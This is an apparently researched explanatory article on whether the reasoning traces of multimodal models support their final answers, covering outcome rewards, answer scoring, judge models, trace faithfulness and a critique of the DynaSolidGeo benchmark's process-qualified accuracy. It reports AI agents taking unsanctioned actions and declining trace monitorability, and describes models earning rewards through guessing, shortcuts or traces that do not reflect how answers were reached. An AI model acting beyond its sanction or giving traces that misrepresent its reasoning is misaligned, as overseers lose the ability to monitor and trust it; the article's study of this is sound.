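# Do the reasoning traces of multimodal models support their answers? Process-qualified accuracy and other tests

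## Reasoning traces, final answers and how models are scored

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, video or audio as well as text and answers in text. A user can give it a photographed geometry problem, a chest X-ray or a video clip and ask a question about it. Many current models write at some length before they answer. They describe the image, try an approach, do some arithmetic and sometimes start again. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the final answer follows it. Developers train thinking models to write a long trace first. Instruct models reply directly, but also write out steps when prompted to.

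Benchmarks, the standard question sets on which researchers compare models, mostly score only the final answer. *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this practice in visual mathematics, where a model can misread a diagram and still give the right number. Some newer scores also take the reasoning trace into account. One of them, process-qualified accuracy (October 2025), counts an answer only if it is correct and a second model finds that the written reasoning supports it. How much such a score can establish depends on how a model produces its trace and its answer.

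### From an image to a trace and an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces of text represented as lists of numbers. To let it process images, developers add an encoder, which turns an image into numerical features, and a connecting module, which converts those features into the format the language model uses for words. *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this three-part design as the usual one.

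For example, *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for how Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model from 2025, converts an image into tokens. Its encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each representing sixteen patches, alongside the words of the question. Some fine detail can be lost before any reasoning starts.

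From here on the process is ordinary text generation. The model writes only text tokens, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains; the visual ones are pure input. *Genesis* (2026) gives the standard formula for a response $o$ of $T$ tokens, given an image $I$ and a question $q$:

$$\pi(o \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(o_t \mid I, q, o_{<t})$$

In words: the model picks each token $o_t$ with a probability that depends on the image, the question and everything it has written so far. Now split the response into a trace $z$ and an answer $a$. The same formula becomes

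$$\pi(z, a \mid I, q) = \pi(z \mid I, q)\,\pi(a \mid I, q, z)$$

and the last factor is the one to look at. The trace $z$ appears in it, so the trace can influence the answer: a wrong length in line three is there for the model to use in line nine. But $I$ and $q$ appear in it too. The visual tokens stay available until the last word, and nothing in the architecture forces the answer to go through the trace.

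Accounts of step-by-step reasoning often assume that a model's answer depends on the steps it writes. For example, Zhu and colleagues write the probability of an answer as a sum over chains of steps $r_1, \dots, r_n$ in which the answer depends only on the final step, $P(y \mid r_n)$. This fairly describes how written reasoning is supposed to work, but researchers need experiments to find out whether a given model works that way on a given question.

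### What an outcome reward checks

Much of the training that produces thinking models is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, write it as

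$$r(y) = \mathbb{I}[\text{Verify}(a, a^*) = 1], \qquad y = [z, a]$$

where $a^*$ is the reference answer and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails. The trace $z$ is part of the response $y$ and plays no part in the check. In practice the model puts its reasoning between two markers and its answer in a box, a format that *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) also describes, and the program looks only in the box.

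Jia and colleagues give an example in which the reasoning trace ends with $X = -11$ but the boxed answer is 10. The response earns full reward because 10 matches the reference answer.

The reward also treats every part of a response alike. Jia and colleagues sample eight responses per question and train on how each one compares with the group. If three of the eight are correct, all three get the same boost, and so does every token in them, as Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *ASTERISM*. A misread label in a correct response is therefore reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

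Developers still have good reasons to use outcome rewards. A program can check the answers to many reasoning tasks deterministically, nobody has to annotate individual steps, and *StructReward* (2026) notes that such rewards scale well. Outcome rewards can also improve the trace. If a question is very hard to get right without sound steps, responses with sound steps will earn the reward more often, and training will favour them. But this doesn't work well when a question has a shortcut. In the multi-image questions that Cho and colleagues study, an answer read off a single image earns as much as one that combines several. Some developers add a second reward for including a reasoning section. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) describes such a pair of rewards for a model that checks images, and observes that the model can still score well by guessing or following superficial patterns, since neither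 reward depends on the content of the reasoning.

### How answers get marked

The simplest scoring method is exact match, in which a program extracts the answer from the response and compares it with the key. In multiple choice, the key is a letter. Extraction can introduce errors. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, found that the official scorers of two video benchmarks accept only a bare option letter, so a correct answer in a full sentence counts as wrong. Cho and colleagues scored the same outputs from 21 models with the official code of eight benchmarks and again with their own scorer. Accuracy on a benchmark changed by up to 17.5 percentage points, and up to 25 of the 210 pairs of models swapped places in the ranking.

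Numerical answers need a tolerance, because two correct calculations can round differently. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) accepts a computed value within 5% of the answer key, and also reports results at 20%. But a tolerance also lets some mistakes through. For example, using 3 for π in the area of a circle gives an error of about 4.5%, which is within the 5% tolerance.

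Free-text answers are harder still to score, and researchers usually have another model compare them with the reference. Piercy and colleagues had two models mark the same set of Gemini 3.6 Flash's answers to questions from the video benchmark NExT-QA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 63.2% of them correct, and GPT-5.4 mini marked 54.0% correct. When Gemini could see the answer options, it scored 86.7% on the same questions. Reported accuracy on NExT-QA can therefore depend on which model marks the answers and whether the answer options are shown.

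### Right answers by other routes

Answer accuracy (AA) is the share of questions whose final answer is correct, regardless of how the model reached it. Correct guesses count too, and random guessing among five options succeeds a fifth of the time on average.

Besides guessing, a model given answer options can eliminate implausible ones, work backwards from each to see which fits, or pick up on how they are arranged. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a control experiment on volume questions in which the five options were listed in order of size and the correct one was always third. Accuracy averaged 39 points higher than on open-ended versions of the same questions. Without any image, Gemma4-31B scored 100% by choosing the third option every time.

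*Execution-grounded evaluation* found faulty answer keys in 19 of 67 question templates. Removing those templates raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points when models had to compute the answer, but by only 2 to 6 points in multiple choice. Apparently, models fairly often picked the option marked correct even when the key was faulty, and sound reasoning probably wouldn't have led them to it.

A model can also answer from what it already knows or can infer from the wording of the question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and tested four leading models of 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Their traces described the missing images in detail, and these descriptions were not noticeably different from those written with an image present. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised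 accuracy, which suggests that the models had learned its patterns, or some of its test questions, from their training data.

Newer models still have this problem. Piercy and colleagues found that models scored well above chance on six benchmarks without the video. They add that this result alone does not show whether the models had memorised the questions, used general knowledge or benefited from badly written options. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46% of questions. That figure is generous, since only one of the five had to be right. Cho and colleagues audited 32,688 multi-image questions from 19 benchmarks and concluded that 24.2% of them can be answered from one image or the question alone.

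Finally, two errors can cancel and produce a correct answer. Suppose a diagram shows a right triangle with legs of 6 and 4 and marks the midpoint of the longer leg. The area is 12. If a model uses 3 as the length of the longer leg and then forgets to halve the product, it also gets 3 × 4 = 12. Any of the marking methods above would accept this answer. Faulty working behind right answers seems to be common, at least in text-only grade-school mathematics, where *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found it often, and more often on harder problems.

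### Judge models

Telling these cases apart requires reading the trace. Expert readers are slow and benchmarks have thousands of questions, so researchers mostly use a judge model, which is a model prompted or trained to score another model's output.

Jia and colleagues use a judge model as a training signal. The judge, an open-weight OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20b, receives the question, the trace, the answer and a rubric that describes what scores between 0 and 1 mean. The rubric covers logical coherence, the quality of the calculations, whether the conclusion is complete and whether the trace expresses uncertainty honestly. The judge writes a short comment and then a number. It never receives the image, so it can catch a trace that contradicts itself, but it can't tell when an angle given as 40° in the trace is 50° in the diagram.

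Comparing a short answer with a reference is much easier than judging a trace, yet the two markers on NExT-QA still differed by nine points. A judge of traces also needs instructions about what to look for. A trace may reach the same conclusion as the answer, contain steps that justify it, describe the image accurately, or have affected the model's answer, and it can do some of these without the others.

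### Who reads traces, and who can

People read traces to decide whether to believe an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well this works. They showed high-school graduates eight hard exam problems each, with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers, and another 25 also saw the full traces. The trace readers accepted 76% of the right answers, compared with 61% in the answer-only group. Judging from overall accuracy, they also accepted about 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 53% in the answer-only group.

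Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them. That seems a little harsh given these numbers, since most of the extra acceptance went to right answers, though the groups are small. Still, people who saw the whole trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which readers' trust was higher when they agreed with the model's verdict and when they missed errors in the reasoning.

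Developers read traces to find out where an answer went wrong. AI companies also run automated monitors over the traces of AI agents, looking for signs that an agent is planning something harmful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recount that OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions in an incident involving the company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI said its trace monitoring would likely have caught these actions had it been running. Monitoring only helps if the trace reflects what the model is doing. In September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well its GPT-6 Astra model can be monitored this way, and Google DeepMind called monitoring "more challenging" for Gemini 4 Argon than for earlier models, though it still found the traces legible and informative.

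Most people outside the companies never see a raw trace from these models. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns one. Customers can request a summary written by a separate model, but even that is off by default on current Claude models. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and provides a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 models, offers summaries too and advises developers to study them when an answer is disappointing. According to Davies and Bearman, companies keep traces secret because competitors could train their own models on them and because traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

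This limits what outsiders can score. A benchmark can ask one of these models to show its steps, but the model writes those steps in its visible reply, after its hidden reasoning. The benchmark can otherwise use a summary of that reasoning written by another model. Researchers who want the trace itself can use models that expose it, as Palod and colleagues did with DeepSeek R1, or negotiate access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, obtained raw traces from several developers in early 2026 under agreed terms.

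## What it means for a trace to be consistent with an answer

Researchers who call a trace consistent with its answer can mean any of four properties: agreement, support, grounding or dependence. Below, x is the question and image, t is the trace and a is the final answer.

### Four properties

A trace t agrees with an answer a if the conclusion reached in t is a. If the working ends in 60 and the answer box contains 60 cm³, the two agree. Anyone can check this without knowing geometry or seeing the image.

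A trace t supports an answer a if its steps are valid and lead to a without gaps. Descriptions of the image count as premises, so support requires only that a would follow if the image were as t describes it. A trace that supports its answer also agrees with it, since valid steps that lead to 60 cannot end at 48. But a trace can agree with its answer without supporting it, for example by reaching 60 through invalid steps.

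Grounding means that t's descriptions of the image are true, regardless of the answer a. A trace that hardly mentions the image can be well grounded because it makes few claims that could be false.

Dependence means that a would change if t changed in a relevant way. More exactly, let $t_0$ be the trace that the model wrote. The answer depends on it if, for some relevant alternative $t'$,

$$P(a \mid x, \mathrm{do}(t = t')) \neq P(a \mid x, \mathrm{do}(t = t_0))$$

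The "do" comes from causal inference and marks a value that an experimenter sets by hand. Here the experimenter replaces the model's own trace with t′, leaves the question and image alone, and lets the model write an answer. Because the trace affects the answer only through its text, the probability of an answer a is the last factor in the earlier formula, $\pi(a \mid I, q, z)$, with a different z. Dependence is a matter of degree, since the swap might lower the probability of answering 60 from 0.99 to 0.01, or only to 0.9.

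Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, use nearly the same definition. They write Z for the instruction, X for the trace and Y for the answer, and measure the average effect of a changed trace as

$$\mathrm{ATE} = E(Y \mid Z, \mathrm{do}(X)) - E(Y \mid Z)$$

The experiments score Y only as right or wrong, so this average misses a switch from one wrong answer to another. Comparing the whole distribution of answers would detect such a switch.

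### One box and four traces

The example in this table is an image of a box with edges marked 3, 4 and 5, with a question asking for the box's volume. The model gives the correct answer, 60, in every row.

| Trace before the answer 60 | Agreement | Support | Grounding | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The edges are 6, 2 and 5. 6 × 2 × 5 = 60." | yes | yes | no | open |
| "The edges are 3, 4 and 5. 3 × 4 = 12, and 12 × 5 = 48." | no | no | yes | open |
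| "The edges are 3, 4 and 5. 3 × 4 × 5 = 60", from a model that had already settled on 60 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "The edges are 3, 4 and 5. 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, and 12 × 5 = 60", from a model that answers with whatever number its trace ends on | yes | no | yes | yes |

The trace with edges 6, 2 and 5 reaches the correct answer only because 6 × 2 happens to equal 3 × 4. A judge model that receives the text without the image cannot detect that the edges are wrong.

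The model evidently did not copy its answer from the last line of the trace that ends at 48. It may still have used the 12 from the line before, so the answer may or may not depend on the trace.

The last two rows describe the model because the text alone would not show whether the answer depends on the trace. A model that can reach 60 only by writing out the product could produce the same words as one whose answer was already fixed at 60 before it wrote the trace.

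Something like this early settling happens in text-only models. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, researchers could read the eventual answer from a model's internal activations well before the answer appeared in the text. The pattern varied with the model and the difficulty of the task, and on some tasks the answer did seem to emerge through the written steps. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) describes a point, often a single step, where tentative guesses give way to a stable answer. The steps after it leave the answer's probability unchanged, and stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of performance. Those later steps could be sound and still not affect the answer, while the steps before the boundary may affect it.

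The activation evidence calls for caution because, as *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out, an answer can be decodable early without the model being committed to it. When the researchers made their models answer at successive points in the trace, the answer usually became stably correct only near the end.

### Hard cases

Real traces are messier than the ones in the table, and a definition of support has to give some verdict on them.

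Some errors cannot affect the result. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LogiNumSynth*, a generator of puzzles that mix logic and arithmetic, give an example in which a model should compute an intermediate value of 25,913 and gets 26,047 instead. The final step is

$$\min(88 \times 26047 - 96,\ -69) = -69$$

The first quantity would still be above two million with the right value, so the answer is −69 either way. Under Liu and colleagues' scoring, the answer counts as correct and the process gets 0.6 out of 1.

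The trace probably should not count as supporting −69, because its final step uses a false number. A more charitable reader could say that it does, since any positive whole number would have worked there. A trace that only noted that the value was positive and large would have supported the answer. An error that no later step uses does not weaken the argument. For example, if the box trace also gives the surface area as 92 instead of 94 but never uses that figure, its argument for 60 is intact.

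The puzzle also shows that "relevant", in the definition of dependence, has to mean that t′ leads to a different answer. Replacing 26,047 with 25,913 would not change the answer even of a model that followed its trace exactly, whereas replacing it with −5 would, because 88 × (−5) − 96 = −536. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), a benchmark of 7,186 problems with misleading reasoning to insert, counts a case only if the inserted reasoning favours a different answer from the model's own. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) checked by hand that each number they corrupted was essential to the correct answer.

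A model sometimes corrects an early error in its trace. For example, it might read the box's edges as 3, 4 and 6, get 72, then notice that the last edge is 5 and answer 60. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes labelling a step wrong if it builds on the error, and right if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) suggests removing whatever the model has retracted and judging the remaining derivation, in which every statement must be true and follow from the statements it rests on. By that standard, the corrected box trace supports 60.

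Not every scorer applies that standard. Yang, He and colleagues tested three open models that score mathematical steps, using solutions that all ended in the correct answer. The scorers accepted 98%, 79% and 93% of the solutions without errors, but only 88%, 27% and 59% of those that included a mistake and its correction.

Suppose the trace computes 72 and the next line is "so the volume is 60", with no mention of a mistake. Nothing leads from 72 to 60, so the trace doesn't support the answer. This is also some evidence about what caused the answer, since the 60 can't simply have come from the line above it. Yee and colleagues separate such silent recoveries from those in which the model points out its error. They couldn't automate the distinction accurately, so they labelled the responses by hand. It is less clear how common silent recoveries are without tampering. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning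 In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for them in ordinary outputs and found none, except where the model had probably seen the problem in training.

Skipped steps are harder to judge by rule. "The edges are 3, 4 and 5, so the volume is 60" leaves out the formula and the multiplication, but nobody who knows what volume is would object. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) calls this kind of judgement inherently subjective. In its example, two sets of annotators differed on whether stating that a part of something is present in that thing was a necessary step. "Without gaps" therefore has to be defined for a particular reader. For a geometry benchmark, that might be someone who knows the standard formulas but has not seen the solution.

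Finally, a valid trace need not resemble the reference solution. A model could slice the box into five layers of twelve unit cubes, or multiply 4 × 5 first. Support is a relation between the trace and the answer, and the reference solution only helps in checking it. In one of Liu and colleagues' puzzles, the reference solution takes five steps, but DeepSeek-R1 found a valid route in two and rightly received full marks. Accepting other routes is safe here because the puzzle generator rules out contradictory conclusions, so any valid route ends at the same answer.

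### Other names for these properties

Lee and Hockenmaier sort researchers' criteria for scoring steps into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. Groundedness is close to grounding, but covers the whole input, including the wording of the question and any supplied documents. A step is valid if it contains no error, meaning that it follows from earlier steps or its calculation is correct. A step is coherent if the preceding text contains its preconditions. For example, "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing before it introduced the 42, even if someone could derive that number. Support combines validity and coherence along the whole path to the answer.

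Utility is whether a step helps to reach the correct answer. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, turn this into a quantity. Let Y be the correct answer and $X_j$ the model's reasoning up to step j. The information gain of step j is

$$\mathcal{I}(Y; X_j \mid X_{j-1}) = E[\log p(Y \mid X_j)] - E[\log p(Y \mid X_{j-1})]$$

The method estimates how much information each step adds about the correct answer, Y, by training a second model to predict Y from partial traces and recording how much its predictions improve with each step. It assumes that every correct step adds information about Y, and that once the model writing the trace reaches an operation it could not have learned in training, nothing it writes afterwards adds any.

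Information gain measures how much a trace helps another model predict Y, the correct answer, which may differ from the answer given by the model that wrote the trace. It therefore doesn't measure whether that model's answer depends on its trace. In the box problem, the line "6 × 2 × 5 = 60" would make 60 easier to predict even though the edges were misread, and whether or not the model that wrote the line used it.

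"Faithfulness" causes the most confusion. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, its most common meaning is that generated text is logically consistent with the query or with previous steps. Yee and colleagues similarly call reasoning faithful if it makes a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion, which is roughly support. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the other meaning, in which an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether reading a trace is enough to call it faithful or whether that requires an experiment.

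Dependence is a weaker property than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. A model that answers with whatever number its trace ends on depends on the trace, but only on that number, so the steps are a poor account of how it chooses its answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgements of an explanation's quality can only measure plausibility, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They similarly object to human-written reference answers because these bring in people's ideas of what the model should do.

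They also warn against treating usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. A system could explain a text model's outputs by highlighting random content words in the input when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, but the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the model works. A score for reasoning traces could likewise help pick out correct answers without showing how the model reached them.

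*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same distinction for models that explain their answers about images, noting that an explanation can be objectively correct but still unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by different reasoning.

Support also differs from plausibility, since people can find a valid derivation unconvincing or be persuaded by a smooth trace that hides a false step. Reading the trace is the right way to check support if the reader is competent and can see the image. It is much less suited to checking faithfulness, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes as still an open validation problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies with different assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that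 these proxies can rank explanations differently.

### From support to cause

It is tempting to conclude from a sound trace that the trace produced the answer. Laid out in steps, the inference goes like this:

1. The steps of t are valid and lead to a.
2. The model wrote t before a, and had t in its input when it wrote a.
3. A model that followed the steps of t would answer a.
4. So this model answered a because of t.

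A good judge can establish the first premise. The second describes how text generation works, and the third follows from the first. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because none of the premises rules out that x alone was enough to make the model answer a. The missing premise, dependence, is that with the same x and a trace that led to a different answer, the model would have been less likely to answer a.

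A sound derivation of 60 is unlikely to appear next to the answer 60 by chance, but neither need have led to the other, because the image and question can produce both. A model that recognises a 3 × 4 × 5 box may be able to state its volume and also to write a sound derivation, just as a teacher can. Bao and colleagues call this a common cause and contrast it with a causal chain, in which the instruction leads to the trace and the trace to the answer. They note that the response alone hardly reveals a common cause until the trace and the answer visibly conflict.

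Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, make the problem exact with a toy task. A small text model receives an expression $e_1$, such as 2 × 9 − 19. It writes an intermediate step $e_2$, here 18 − 19, and then a solution, here 96, because the arithmetic wraps around at 97. The model could compute the solution in either of two ways:

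$$\text{stepwise: } f_2(e_2) \qquad\qquad \text{skip-step: } f(e_1)$$

The stepwise rule uses only the written step, while the skip-step rule ignores it and works from the original expression. When the written step is correct, both rules give the same answer, $f_2(e_2) = f(e_1)$, so two models using different rules would write identical text and no judge could tell them apart by reading it. Their answers differ only when $e_2$ is wrong. Similarly, if someone changes the 5 in the box trace to a 6, a model that uses its trace answers 72 and a model that works from the image answers 60.

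Which rule a model learns depends on its training. Wang and colleagues' models could have fitted error-free training data perfectly with either rule, and they learned to use the written step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simpler rules, since finishing from $e_2$ takes one operation and starting again from $e_1$ takes two. When they corrupted enough of the intermediate steps in the training data, the models began to skip those steps. It is hard to know how far this applies to large multimodal models. For a question that a model has memorised, skipping the written step may well be the simpler rule.

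Philosophers draw a similar distinction between having a reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) defines the basing relation as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. Bondy and Carter observe in *Well-Founded Belief* that people often have good reasons for a belief but hold it for other, bad ones. A student who copies 60 from a neighbour and then writes out 3 × 4 × 5 has an excellent reason for the answer but didn't use it to get the answer. A grader who sees only the paper can't detect this. DynaSolidGeo, the solid-geometry benchmark that introduced process-qualified accuracy, uses the word "causal" in connection with its scoring, but its judge, like the grader, can't tell whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

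Showing that the answer depends on the trace would close the gap, though dependence is a slightly stronger condition than the conclusion requires. A model might normally take its answer from the trace but check it against the image. If an experimenter changed the trace to end at 72 instead of 60, this check could lead the model to answer 60 anyway. The original trace may still have produced the original answer, with the image as a backup. An unchanged answer therefore does not prove that the original trace had no effect. Han and colleagues' definition of causal influence partly addresses this problem, because it also counts a change in the reasoning that the model writes after the inserted text, even if the final answer stays the same.

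Traces that haven't been altered can also give some evidence of whether a model's answers depend on them. If a model often answers correctly after faulty traces, its answers probably come partly from somewhere else, unless the errors happen to cancel. Many models could probably work out 3 × 4 × 5 without writing anything down, but if a model fails at a long calculation when it must answer at once and succeeds when it can write out the steps, the writing presumably helps. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes difficulty as one way to identify cases where a model relies on its trace, but adds that this doesn't prove that the model uses only the trace. A model may not rely on what its working says even when a task seems to need written steps. When Bao and colleagues replaced numbers in GPT-3.5 Turbo's working on six- and nine-digit additions with random digits, its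 accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.4%, which was not a statistically significant change.

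## Process-qualified accuracy: how it is computed and what it found

Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025) introduced process-qualified accuracy in *DynaSolidGeo* because they believe a model truly solves a problem only if its reasoning is sound and supports its answer. Their benchmark covers solid geometry, where a model has to work out a three-dimensional shape from a flat picture.

### Questions that change with each run

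Wu and colleagues built the benchmark from 503 seed questions, which they took from Chinese university entrance exams, competitions such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and training books. Each seed question is a pair of small programs. Given a random seed, the programs relabel the points, change the lengths and camera angle, draw the figure and compute the answer. Running each pair with three random seeds gave 1,509 questions. The team also turned multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones so that models could not use the options as hints.

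One seed question concerns a cube with edge $a$. A point P lies on the circle inscribed in the top face, and a point Q lies on a circle through four of the cube's vertices. How close can P and Q get? In the reference solution, P is always $a\sqrt{2}/2$ from the centre of the cube and Q is always $a\sqrt{3}/2$ from it. By the triangle inequality,

$$PQ \ge \frac{a(\sqrt{3}-\sqrt{2})}{2}$$

and P and Q reach this minimum when they lie on the same ray from the centre. With an edge of 84.5, the answer is about 13.43. A model could get this number by subtracting the two distances without checking that the minimum is attainable. Its answer would be right, but its argument would have a gap. Mathematics students at Peking University, including gold medallists from the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, prepared reference solutions like this one for every seed question.

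Every model did worse on the generated questions than on the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped the most, by 20.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues suspect that models had memorised some of the originals. The generated questions only partly protect against memorisation. In the sample questions the paper prints, the program multiplies all the lengths by one factor, which leaves angles and ratios unchanged. One question asks for the ratio of a cylinder's surface area to that of the sphere inscribed in it. The answer is 3/2 at any size, so a model that has memorised 3/2 will still answer correctly.

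The rescaling can also produce impossible questions. One sample question describes a cylinder with a base radius of 169.0 and a surface area of 5,309.29. No such cylinder exists, because its two bases alone would have an area of about 179,000. The program apparently multiplied the area by the same factor as the lengths instead of by its square. No valid derivation can start from these numbers, so a process score for this question means very little. The number of other questions with this fault is unknown.

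### Three scores

Let $N = 503$ be the number of seed questions and $K = 3$ the number of random seeds. For question $i$ in batch $k$, let $a_{k,i}$ be the model's answer, $g_{k,i}$ the answer key and $S_{k,i}$ the score for the reasoning. The three measures are

$$\mathrm{AA} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k,i} \mathbb{I}[a_{k,i} = g_{k,i}]$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k,i} S_{k,i}$$

$$\mathrm{PA} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k,i} \mathbb{I}[a_{k,i} = g_{k,i} \text{ and } S_{k,i} \ge 0.75]$$

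AA is answer accuracy. A program reads the answer from a box on the last line and accepts numbers within 1% of the answer key. PS, the process score, is the average reasoning score, with a wrong answer scored 0 regardless of its reasoning. PA, process-qualified accuracy, is the share of questions with a right answer and a reasoning score of at least 0.75.

A judge model, Alibaba's open-weight text model Qwen3-14B, scores the reasoning. It receives the text of the problem, the reference solution and the response. Wu and colleagues ask it whether the response "CAUSALLY SUPPORTS its final answer" and set three criteria, each with a cap on the score for responses that fail it.

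| Criterion | What the response must do | Cap if broken |
|---|---|---|
| S1, Logical Alignment | Reach its stated result by a coherent derivation, with matching variables and units and no jump to the conclusion | 0.50 |
| S2, No Extraneous Information | Avoid essential premises that are neither in the problem nor standard theorems | 0.50 |
| S3, Use of Key Dependencies | Use the key geometric relations in the problem, such as parallel or perpendicular lines | 0.75 |

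The judge then picks one of five scores:

| Score | Name | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Full Causality | Meets S1 to S3, with a complete derivation and no contradictions |
| 0.75 | Near Causality | Meets S1 to S3, with one minor lapse such as a trivial arithmetic slip |
| 0.50 | Partial Support | Meets at least S1 and has some key relations, but does not get all the way to the result |
| 0.25 | Marginally Related | Has a few correct facts with little connection to the result |
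| 0.00 | Not Supportive/Incorrect | Contradicts itself, argues in a circle, relies on a wrong relation or ends at a different result |

If the judge is uncertain, it should choose the lower score. It prints only the number, so nobody can check its reasons afterwards.

### Scoring the box

Suppose two models are asked for the volume of the earlier box with edges 3, 4 and 5, and the question gives these lengths in words, as most of the sample questions do. Both answer 60. One writes "3 × 4 × 5 = 60", which is a complete derivation and should score 1.00. The other writes "3 + 4 + 5 = 12, and 12 × 5 = 60". Adding the edges has nothing to do with volume, so this trace relies on a wrong relation and should score 0. Over these two responses, AA is 100%, while PS and PA are both 50%.

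Now suppose the sound trace mistakenly gives its result in square centimetres. This is a notation slip, so its score drops to 0.75. PS falls to 37.5%, but PA stays at 50% because 0.75 still passes.

PA can therefore be higher than PS. To see when, let $p_s$ be the share of all questions that have a right answer and a reasoning score of $s$. Scores of 1 and 0 contribute equally to PA and PS, which leaves

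$$\mathrm{PA} - \mathrm{PS} = \tfrac{1}{4}p_{0.75} - \tfrac{1}{2}p_{0.5} - \tfrac{1}{4}p_{0.25}$$

PA exceeds PS if near-perfect traces sufficiently outnumber the half-supported ones. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct has a PS of 40.8% and a PA of 41.4%. But PA can never exceed AA, since every answer that counts towards PA is also correct.

### Loose ends in the rubric

A trace that breaks only S3 can score up to 0.75, which is the pass mark. This conflicts with Wu and colleagues' formula for the process score, in which 0.75 or more means the response met all the criteria. It also conflicts with their description of "Near Causality", which requires S3. A judge that follows the 0.75 cap would pass the trace, while one that follows the description would give it 0.50 and fail it.

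S1 has a similar problem. The description of "Partial Support" requires S1, but it also lists jumping to the conclusion, which violates S1, as a typical fault. This affects PS but not PA, because every score the judge could choose in this case is below the pass mark.

The published averages limit how much the pass mark can matter. Right answers that fail contribute at most half their number to PS, and some algebra then gives

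$$4(\mathrm{PA} - \mathrm{PS}) \;\le\; p_{0.75} \;\le\; 2(\mathrm{AA} + \mathrm{PA}) - 4\,\mathrm{PS}$$

For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which has an AA of 41.9%, between 2.4% and 3.4% of questions must have scored exactly 0.75, allowing for rounding. With a pass mark of 1.00, the share of its right answers that fail would rise from about 1% to between 7% and 9%. Some of the traces that scored 0.75 may have broken S3 and others may have had a harmless slip, but Wu and colleagues do not report individual scores, so readers can't tell which.

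It is also unclear what the reference solution is for, since the judge receives it but its instructions forbid using any numbers or steps from it to score the response. The rule presumably protects valid solutions that take a different route, but it also stops the judge from using the reference to notice that a model misread the figure.

This matters because the judge, Qwen3-14B, can't see the figure. When the question states all the lengths, the judge can compare the trace with the text, so S2 should catch a model that uses edges of 6, 2 and 5. The judge can't check lengths that appear only in the figure.

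The counting questions are the extreme case. The sample questions consist of one sentence, "Please count how many rectangular prisms are in the figure", and all the other information is in the picture. Six of the 14 models with process scores have identical AA, PS and PA on counting, so practically every right count got full marks. Wu and colleagues conclude that counting requires such rigorous reasoning that right answers are less prone to hallucination or inconsistency, but a simpler explanation is that the judge could not check the counts.

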